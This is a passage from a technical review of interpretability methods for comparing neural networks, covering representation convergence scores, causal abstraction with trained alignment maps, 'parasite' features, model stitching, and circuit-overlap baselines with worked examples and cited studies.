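### Which relationships converge

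A follow-up study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes the conclusion that only local relationships converge. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The contrast between their results might therefore have less to do with whether a score is local or global than with whether it requires the numerical similarities to agree.

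To separate the two, they introduce a global score that ignores distances. They connect the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. For $n$ inputs, the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. If four inputs have links A–B, B–C and C–D in one model and A–B, B–C and B–D in the other, the score is 2/3.

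You and colleagues then make both this score and mKNN stricter by giving less weight to a shared link if its length differs between the models. After dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile, they give the link between inputs $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left|\ln \tilde D_X(i,j)-\ln \tilde D_Y(i,j)\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the rescaled distances. Here τ sets how closely the distances must agree, and is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration formula. A 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.99 at τ = 1, to 0.37 at τ = 0.01, and to practically zero at τ = 0.0001.

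You et al. applied the calibration method of Gröger et al. to vision and language models. Both the local and the global score generally rose with capability when distances were ignored. As the distance requirement became stricter, both scores fell and rose less with capability. Video and text models showed the same pattern. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but applies much more to which inputs are related than to how far apart they are.

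The evidence that distances matter more than scale seems good, but the strictest setting penalises differences of one part in ten thousand, and separately trained networks could hardly be expected to agree that closely. The spanning tree also captures local structure, because when no two distances are equal, it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the overlap between two trees is the same local agreement that mKNN measures.

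These results bear on McCann's hypothesis because a rotation preserves every distance. If two seeds differ only by a rotation, any two tokens must be exactly as far apart in one seed as in the other. A researcher could check this by comparing those distances, without fitting a rotation or training an SAE. The outcome can't be inferred from the vision and language results, because McCann's seeds share their architecture and training data and could easily be more alike than the networks in those results. Running an untrained network on the same tokens would indicate how much of any agreement comes from the inputs alone.

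## Mappings flexible enough to match any two networks

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what a network computes, while similarity scores compare internal states without one. A researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables, and swaps states between inputs. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if every swap affects the output in the same way as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Two networks that implement the same algorithm would then share a mechanism, at the algorithm's level of detail. This test is stricter than comparing outputs only if the map can't perform the computation itself.

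### Scoring an algorithm by swapping states

The first section defined interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable held in particular neurons. More generally, an alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a hidden state $h$ into an equally long list of coordinates $z=\phi(h)$, some of which stand for the variable. To swap the variable from a source input $s$ into a base input $b$, the researcher takes those coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base, and maps back:

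$$h_{b\leftarrow s}=\phi^{-1}\big(z_s^{\text{variable}},\;z_b^{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The rest of the network then runs from $h_{b\leftarrow s}$. IIA is still the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

Suppose a network computes XOR by copying two binary inputs, a and b, into two hidden neurons, taking the absolute difference between them, and answering 1 if the difference is above 0.5. A researcher proposes a different algorithm for XOR, which sets v to 1 if both inputs are 1, then answers 1 if at least one input is 1 and v is 0. Comparing outputs can't rule this algorithm out, because its outputs always match the network's. The researcher guesses that the first neuron holds v and tries all 16 swaps. Each cell gives the algorithm's prediction, then the network's output.

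| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Nine of the 16 pairs match, so IIA is 0.56. Swapping the second neuron gives the same score. An algorithm that fits the network better sets v to the value of a and answers 1 if v differs from b. It matches on all 16 pairs when the first neuron is swapped. The test can therefore distinguish the two algorithms if the researcher may only use the neurons as they are.

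Researchers rarely expect a single neuron to encode a variable, so they usually train the map φ. The standard method, distributed alignment search, first sets how many coordinates represent the variable. It then adjusts φ by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

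Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions some φ gives a perfect score to any algorithm that solves the task. The XOR network shows how:

1. Give each hidden state its own number and use that number for both coordinates. The states for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4).
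2. A swap now produces a pair such as (4, 2), which records that the source was (1, 1) and the base was (1, 0).
3. The wrong algorithm predicts 0 for that swap. Let φ⁻¹ send (4, 2) to a hidden state that no input produces but for which the network answers 0, such as (0.5, 0.5).
4. For the pair (1, 4), the algorithm predicts 1. Let φ⁻¹ send it to an unused state for which the network answers 1, such as (3, 1), and treat the other ten pairs in the same way.

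The wrong algorithm now scores 16 out of 16, although the network still only computes a difference. The map is a lookup table that returns a hidden state with the desired answer.

The general proof builds such a map layer by layer, under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images. Swaps can then create only countably many combinations, while uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer, so φ never runs out of unused ones.
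- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct. Neither of the XOR networks in the first section satisfies this, since each gives two of the inputs the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers satisfy it with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible answer without a tie. A language model could violate this if its final layer is too narrow for its vocabulary.
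- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task. Swapping an input's state with itself changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answers must already be right.

This result goes further than that of Méloux and colleagues, who found thousands of explanations in single networks. Any two networks that solve the task and meet the other assumptions implement every algorithm for it, so finding an algorithm that fits both is not evidence that they share a mechanism.

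### What trained maps can do

A lookup table that exists in principle may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and scored them on held-out swaps. The identity map uses the neurons as they are, and a search picks which ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, like a Procrustes rotation, but fitted to make swaps succeed rather than to match activations. The non-linear map is a small invertible neural network.

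The first task takes four vectors and asks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons solves it almost perfectly. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell substantially at the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence that the network no longer uses these variables there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

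Another candidate stores the first vector unchanged and does everything else in one step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it, roughly chance. The non-linear map scored above 99% on its training data when that data contained only 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% when it contained 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the invertible network was probably too small to represent the map the proof describes. The task's inputs are also continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

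The second task is the name completion from the first section, where a model must work out who received the drink. The algorithm's variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, although less accurately.

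These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They probably arise because a random transformer's hidden state still carries information about the words in the sentence. A flexible map can learn to work out the name order from that information and then produce a state that makes the model output the right name. If so, the score measures what the map has learned rather than what the model computes.

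The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which is the best evidence in the paper for trusting linear maps. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

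The test sentences in these experiments were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random model. It still scored perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map also scored reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently memorised facts about particular names.

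A search for a map can also miss an alignment that exists. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. One seed never learned the task. On another, they found no alignment even with the non-linear map. They attribute this to poor training of the map, since they did little tuning. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence that two seeds differ, unless the researcher has shown that the same search succeeds on a known match.

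### Parasite features

Linear maps can't act as lookup tables, but they can connect unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a subject's gender controlling whether the next verb is "is" or "are". No competent model should work this way, because in English the choice depends only on the subject's number.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" if n is above 0, and g has no effect on the verb. With a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base state to

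$$h_{b\leftarrow s}=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction that the map reads from, $w$ is the direction that it writes to, and ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). If the base is "man", at (−1, −1), and the source is "woman", at (1, −1), the map reads a difference of 2 and moves the base to (1, 1). The model then writes "are". In the other direction, "woman" moves to (−1, −3) and the model writes "is". Every swap between the genders has the effect that the absurd algorithm predicts.

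A parasite feature is a combination of this kind, in which the map links a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the inputs form tight enough clusters. For example, let w = (1, k), and suppose that g varies by up to 0.1 either way within each gender. The closest man and woman are then 1.8 apart in g, and n has to rise by more than 1 between them, so k must be above 0.56. Two men can differ by 0.2, which must raise n by less than 1, so k must also be below 5, and any value between these limits works.

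The proof also requires the model's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm's, a condition the theorem doesn't list. Swapping between two identical "woman" states changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the algorithm predicts "are". The gender experiment avoids this conflict by counting "no change" as correct for swaps within a gender. A researcher who scored those swaps against the algorithm's predictions would immediately reject the algorithm. That check doesn't help when the algorithm gives the right answers, as in the team's second experiment.

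The maps in these experiments were barely more flexible than rotations. Each rotated the whole state, then stretched two coordinates along a pair of perpendicular axes, which added only three adjustable numbers. In Pythia-1b, such a map let the subject's gender control the verb on held-out sentences. Nobody would seriously propose that mechanism, so this result is mainly a proof of concept.

The addition experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. According to a hypothesis from a published benchmark of interpretability methods, it may use a carry variable, which is 1 when the units add up to more than 9. If so, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one.

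The same procedure found "carry variables" that changed the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, all with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7 to the answer. Finding a variable that changes the answer by 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model has a real carry variable, though it may still have one in a form that these maps can't find.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The model is nearly as accurate without the subspace, but its accuracy is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random-subspace average, so the subspace may play a small part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for a missing component, which makes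 a small drop hard to interpret.

Restricting the map to rotations makes parasites harder to build but doesn't rule them out. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same unit vector, (cos θ, sin θ). Swapping "woman" into "man" then raises n by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is at most 1, only enough to bring n to the threshold. If the model encoded gender as −3 and 3 instead, the rise could be as large as 3, which would take n to 2 and produce "are". Parasites can therefore exist under a rotation if the inputs are far enough apart relative to the shift that the output needs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect.

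Their results vary between models. On the gender task, they measured how much a swap raised the relative odds of the intended verb form. In Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5b, the factor at the best layer was about 8 for rotations and 17 for the more flexible maps. In GPT-2 medium, it was about 12 for both. Sutter, Yao and colleagues mention that the rotations may have found parasites there, but didn't investigate further.

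It isn't always clear that a parasite is a false finding. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain only informally. A similar question came up in 2024, when Makelov and colleagues described "illusions" in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily unfaithful to the model. That argument seems weaker for gender and verb number, or for a carry of 7, where we have independent reasons to think the model doesn't compute what the map suggests.

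### Stitching two networks together

Causal abstraction compares each network with an algorithm, while model stitching compares two networks directly. A researcher cuts both networks at some layer and joins the front of one, $f$, to the back of the other, $g$, through a trained layer $T$:

$$\text{stitched}(x)=g_{\text{back}}\big(T(f_{\text{front}}(x))\big)$$

The two networks stay frozen, and $T$ is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If the stitched network performs about as well as $g$, the researcher concludes that the networks have compatible representations at that layer. Researchers have used this test to argue that networks with different starting weights, or even different training objectives, learn similar things.

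Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They build on *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), in which Smith and colleagues found that networks still stitch together well when they are trained to use different visual cues for the same task, or trained on entirely different tasks.

Suppose that in a set of images every 3 is red and every 8 is blue. Network $f$ classifies by colour, and its state is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Network $g$ classifies by shape, and its state is 5 for a 3 and −5 for an 8. On these images, the layer $T(x) = 5x$ maps $f$'s state exactly to $g$'s, and the stitched network makes no mistakes. But the stitched network classifies by colour, so it would call a blue 3 an 8.

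Stitching can succeed even if the two networks learned different tasks. If $f$ sorts its inputs into ten tight groups, an affine layer can map the groups' centres to any ten points that $g$ associates with its own classes, provided the centres are affinely independent, which requires at least nine dimensions. Success then shows only that $f$ keeps the groups apart.

Researchers can train $T$ so that the stitched network gives the correct labels, reproduces $g$'s outputs, or reproduces $g$'s internal state at the join. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider the first two goals too lenient, because $T$ can exploit quirks in how $g$ makes decisions, and the third too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the rest of $g$. As a compromise, they propose training $T$ to match $g$'s states at the join and at every later layer except the output. None of these choices helps with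 the coloured digits, where T(x) = 5x satisfies all of them exactly.

Their main repair changes the images used to train $T$. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until $f$ has almost the same state at the join as it has for the original. The other network, $g$, may still respond quite differently to the two images. They train $T$ to reproduce $g$'s response to the new images, then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

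In the example, an image made to match a red 3 would be red but have no particular shape. If $g$'s states for such images are scattered evenly between −5 and 5, $T$ learns to send 1 to about 0, and the stitched network fails on real 3s. If $f$ had instead classified by shape, the new images would have kept the features of a 3 that $f$ relies on. If $g$ relied on the same features, $T$ would still learn to send $f$'s states for them to 5. Training on correct labels can't distinguish these cases, because it never uses $g$'s response to the new images as a target.

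Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 image classifiers, including networks trained on images with artificial shortcuts. They report that invariance-aware stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different information but look alike under ordinary stitching. They also find that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested.

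The repair could cause false rejections, because two networks that share a mechanism on real images might respond differently to images optimised from noise, which look unlike anything in the training data. There is also no agreed right answer for how similar two such networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues judge their method by whether it meets intuitive expectations.

Brackets can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, so applying the idea to McCann's bracket models would take a different kind of search. A researcher could look for pairs of real strings that the model trained from one seed represents almost identically at some layer, then check whether the model trained from the other seed does the same. Using real strings would also avoid the problem of unnatural inputs.

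### Swapping one variable between two networks

Stitching replaces $g$'s entire state, so $T$ can supply everything that the back of $g$ needs. Model Alignment Search, a method that Satchel Grant proposed in 2025, replaces only part of the state. It trains an invertible linear map for each of two networks, A and B, so that a few coordinates from one can stand in for the same coordinates in the other:

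$$h_B'=M_B^{-1}\big(z_A^{\text{variable}},\;z_B^{\text{rest}}\big),\qquad z_A=M_Ah_A,\quad z_B=M_Bh_B$$

Suppose both networks see a row of items and then have to give one response per item. A has seen three items and B has seen five. If the chosen coordinates hold the count, swapping A's values into B should make B respond three times. Grant reports transferring counts this way between networks trained from different seeds. A successful swap is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a stitched network's accuracy, because B has to combine A's count with its own record of everything else and change its behaviour in a specific way.

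The maps are still linear and invertible, though, so parasites remain possible. Swapping between networks may even make them easier to build. In the gender example, if A's map reads along A's gender direction and B's map reads and writes along B's number direction, a swap sets B's n to A's g. "Woman" in A then makes B write "are". Both maps can be rotations, because the reading and the writing now happen in different networks.

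Swaps within B would expose the error. B's n is −1 for both "man" and "woman", so swapping it between them has no effect, and the predicted change never happens. A researcher should therefore require the same pair of maps to work for swaps within each network and for swaps between the networks in both directions.

### What each safeguard assumes

Restricting the map assumes that the researcher knows how networks store variables. A network that stores a variable in a curved pattern would fail a test that only allows rotations, even if it uses the variable exactly as the algorithm says. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there are reasons to expect that the features are stored linearly. The argument for rotations is stronger when comparing networks trained from two seeds than when comparing a network with an algorithm. Rotating the residual stream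 is an exact symmetry of some transformers, so two such networks could differ by a rotation, while no such symmetry connects a network to an algorithm.

Another option is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. This requires a measure of complexity and a decision about how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read a variable from a network's states, debated this trade-off for years without settling it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled solution for causal abstraction either. Comparing networks avoids part of the problem. For example, simpler maps became sufficient for the name task as Pythia's training went on, which suggests that the network was computing more of the answer itself. But a complexity penalty would hardly affect parasites, since the addition experiment needed only three more numbers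 than a rotation.

Testing a map on new inputs reveals a shortcut if the shortcut fails on those inputs. New names revealed the shortcut in the map for the random Pythia model. New words did not reveal one in another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where the topic of a short review controlled whether the model called it positive or negative. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map on reviews of things like films and dinners, and tested it on concerts and breakfasts. The swap still raised the relative probability of the intended label by a factor of about 37, because the direction that separates food from entertainment also separates the new words. A better test set would separate the suspected shortcut from the claimed variable, as a blue 3 does for the stitched network.

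The remaining safeguard is to require the map to fail on a network that lacks the mechanism. The researcher trains the same kind of map on that network, with the same data and amount of training, and reports both scores. This doesn't require a theory of how networks store variables or a penalty for complexity. But the researcher has to know that the mechanism is absent, and the network can't be so different that any test would reject it. A random network is easy to obtain and would have exposed the non-linear maps on the name task. It may be too easy a control for parasites, because they need a direction that steers the output cleanly and a random network may not have one. A trained decoy would be a harder test but takes more work to build.

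A control that takes less work is to keep the network and change the claim, as the addition experiment did by testing for a carry of 7. A researcher who claims that two bracket models share a depth variable could try to match depth in one model with bracket type in the other, using the same kind of map and the same training. If that also succeeds, the original match is very weak evidence that the models share a depth variable.

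## Testing the claim that two models share a circuit

Instead of fitting a map between two models' internal states, a researcher can extract a circuit from each model and count the components that both circuits contain. The result is easy to report, but it depends on choices that the researcher has to fix first:

- which subgraph to report: only the components that suffice for the right answer, or also those that supply them with information
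- how to extract it, including what replaces an ablated component and how far the loss may rise
- what to count: attention heads, neurons, or the connections between components (edges)
- which components to keep when several have the same score and the circuit has room for only some of them

### Overlap and its random baseline

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

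$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index, J, is 0 for circuits with no heads in common and 1 for identical ones. McCann's circuit search keeps six of the bracket model's eight heads in seed 0. Suppose the same search keeps four heads in another seed, and three of them match heads in seed 0's circuit after alignment. Together the circuits contain seven distinct heads, so J is 3/7, or about 0.43.

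To find out what 0.43 is worth, the researcher can compare it with random circuits of the same sizes. There are 70 ways to choose four heads out of eight, and they overlap with a fixed set of six as follows:

| Heads shared | Number of ways | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 |

Randomly chosen circuits of these sizes score 0.44 on average, so the observed overlap is no better than chance. The score can't exceed 0.67 because one circuit is larger than the other, and random choice reaches that maximum 21% of the time. In a model with so few heads, head overlap can't be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

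In a larger model, the random baseline is very easy to beat. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, estimates the chance overlap of two circuits with k edges each, out of |E| in the whole model, as

$$\frac{k}{2|E|-k}$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at the level of detail Mahale uses, so two random circuits of 200 edges have an overlap score of about 0.003. If the extraction method merely favoured edges in the last layer, the circuits it found would score far higher, even if the networks had nothing else in common.

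### High overlap from a tie rule

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the rule for handling ties can alone decide whether two models seem to share a circuit. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one example, the model has proofs of p and of q and must combine them to prove "p and q". They generated the examples from fixed rules, with random names and irrelevant premises, so they knew which rules each proof required. Four tasks need one rule and five need a combination of rules.

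Their main comparison is between an ordinary (dense) model and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model, they ranked the 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them, and kept the top ten. Many heads had the same count, and the code kept whichever tied heads came first in its list. These are the scores on examples that both models solved:

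| What Sheng and Fu compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Heads, with ties broken by list order | 0.666 |
| Heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Random groups, weighted by their scores in each model | 0.155 |
| Random groups, all equally likely | 0.126 |

Breaking ties by list order produces agreement because the order is the same for both models. If all 1,024 heads were tied, the top ten in each model would be the first ten in the list, a perfect match. Breaking ties at random would give an average score of about 0.005.

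The groups in the table collect connections by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by how those components relate to the single-rule circuits. Their overlap is barely above the weighted baseline (p = 0.32), but it is significantly above the uniform baseline at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.04). The result therefore depends on which random circuits the researcher uses as a baseline. When Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with models at other sparsity levels, the overlap was further above the weighted baseline. At 50% sparsity, for example, the overlap was 0.326 and the baseline was 0.186. Their results don't show that dense and sparse models never share structure.

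Sheng and Fu also compared models with different seeds at the same sparsity, which is closer to McCann's question. The connection groups overlapped by 0.36 to 0.55, more than in the comparison between dense and 75%-sparse models, but they report no random baseline for these figures. Extracting a circuit twice from one model gives an upper reference point. The two extractions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, although in the sparse model random choice alone gave an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

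Low overlap between heads is hard to interpret too. Sheng and Fu identify each head by its layer and number, and head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained networks. If two networks contained the same ten-head circuit in a layer of 128 heads, but numbered those heads in unrelated orders, the Jaccard index would average about 0.04. When Sheng and Fu ranked heads by the loss from ablating each one, the dense and sparse models overlapped by 0.006, about the level of chance. Unless the two models kept a common numbering from shared initial weights, a perfect match could have scored almost as low. Connection groups avoid this problem because they don't use head numbers, but individual heads need to be aligned before they are compared.

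A random circuit is also a weak baseline in tests of what a circuit can do. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the individual rules that make up a combined task and ablated everything else. The model retained 92% of its correct predictions on the combined task, compared with 72% when they kept circuits for the wrong rules and 33% when they kept random components. A researcher who had extracted the wrong circuit and compared it only with random components could easily have mistaken it for the right one.

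### Low overlap within one network

The opposite error is to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. In each model, they extracted one circuit for each of three word sets per condition. They compared circuits only within the same model, so a given head number refers to the same attention head in both circuits.

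The extraction method, ACDC, tests each connection in turn and removes it if doing so hardly changes the output. Two circuits for the same band, extracted from different sets of words, overlapped by 0.38 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. Circuits for different bands overlapped by 0.01 to 0.03 less. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher might take it as evidence that rare and common words use different mechanisms.

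To test that reading, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If the added edges were specific to one band, they should help mostly on that band. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The team calls the ratio of the second gain to the first transfer efficiency, and here it is 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010.

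| Model | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency | Share of full circuit's accuracy from edges in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

The last column covers only the strict core, the edges that appear in every condition. In Pythia-1.4b this core is nearly useless by itself. In the four larger models, a larger majority core, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The team found the same contrast on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

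A strict core, the set of edges shared by every extracted circuit, can fail even if all the circuits use the same computation. Suppose a network sends a signal along two routes, either of which is enough. One extraction keeps the first route and another keeps the second. Each circuit works, but the edges they share include neither route, so the core fails. A researcher who intersects the circuits of two seeds could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the seeds have no working circuit in common.

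This failure can disappear depending on which connections are kept when testing a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the extraction method rejected. Doing so raises the accuracy of Pythia-1.4b's strict core from about 0.12 to about 0.97.

The circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits extracted on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits extracted on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On the agreement task, where the rarer-word circuits aren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reverses in four of the five models.

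Their interchange interventions seem to me weaker evidence than the transfer results.

One test replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from another prompt and checked whether the output followed the other prompt. In the four larger models, it did at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the swap worked best near the end of each model, such as at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the state may already contain the answer, so swapping all of it would change the output regardless of how the model had computed that answer.

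The transfer test is more convincing because Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that it can fail. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the prompt's first token selects one of two rules. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, and transfer efficiency between them was about −6%. Repeated extractions under one rule overlapped by 0.79.

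The team calls this a positive control, but it serves as a decoy because it shows that the test rejects a false match. This decoy is fairly easy to reject, since attention heads and MLPs are very different components. Two ways of copying that both used attention would be harder to tell apart. For the main experiment, the team also estimates that the transfer test would detect an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, 80% of the time.

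These results mean that low overlap between circuits from different seeds is uninformative until the researcher knows how much two circuits from the same seed overlap. The transfer test would also need an alignment between the seeds, because an edge in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

### Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

A coarser description of a circuit might be more stable than a list of edges. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small by asking whether the behaviour in indirect-object identification, the name-completion task from the first section, lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Mahale was interested in documentation under the EU's AI Act. Such documentation would be of little use if two competent analysts gave contradictory accounts of the same system.

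Before the main run, Mahale fixed a grid of seven choices, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the rule for circuit size, and took every option from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the others, no circuit met the size rule. The circuits pointed to the early layers in 47.9% of cases, the late layers in 43.6% and the middle layers in 8.5%. The chance that two analyses disagree is therefore about

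$$1-(0.479^2+0.436^2+0.085^2)=0.57$$

Part of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. The extraction methods are more consistent than chance, but two analysts using circuits with the same number of edges would still name different layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

The 27% is an average over very different cases. Circuits with 10 or 10,000 edges make up about 89% of the same-size pairs. Mahale gives a breakdown by size for a slightly more detailed claim, which also covers how many components the circuit touches:

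| Edges in the circuit | Disagreement, extracted circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Descriptions of extracted circuits with 1,000 edges vary, but descriptions of random circuits that size are always the same, because each one touches every component in the model. Analysts can therefore agree on a description that is uninformative.

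Mahale also disputes that different circuits for one behaviour are functionally interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Knowing which examples one circuit got right therefore barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

This conflicts less with Bayat Makou and colleagues' results than it seems to. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so many of the pairs include a circuit that can barely do the task. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. Pairs of those circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but that isn't strong evidence that they are interchangeable. Two circuits that are each 88% accurate would agree on 79% of examples even if their errors were independent, and two that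 are each 96% accurate would agree on 92%. The case for interchangeability depends on the transfer of accuracy between bands.

Mahale's study covers one model and one task. A planned replication on Pythia-160m had not run when the paper appeared.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, which avoids comparing individual circuits. To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, they find the distance to the nearest one in the other set, then take the largest of these distances. If the implementations of one algorithm sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and those of another at 0 and 3, the distance is 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from the nearest point in the other set.

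Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with their congruity score:

1. Make variants of each model that should keep its mechanism, for example by perturbing components outside its circuit.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and record their hidden states. Score 1 if the first model's variants are at least as close to each other as the first of them is to the second model's variant, and 0 otherwise.
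3. Repeat the comparison with the two models' roles reversed.
4. Run n rounds, add up the scores to get s, and calculate

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

The distance in step 2 is the error left after fitting linear maps in both directions between the two sets of hidden states. With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if a model's own variants are closer in all 200, 0.7 if they are closer in 130, and 1 if they are closer in 100.

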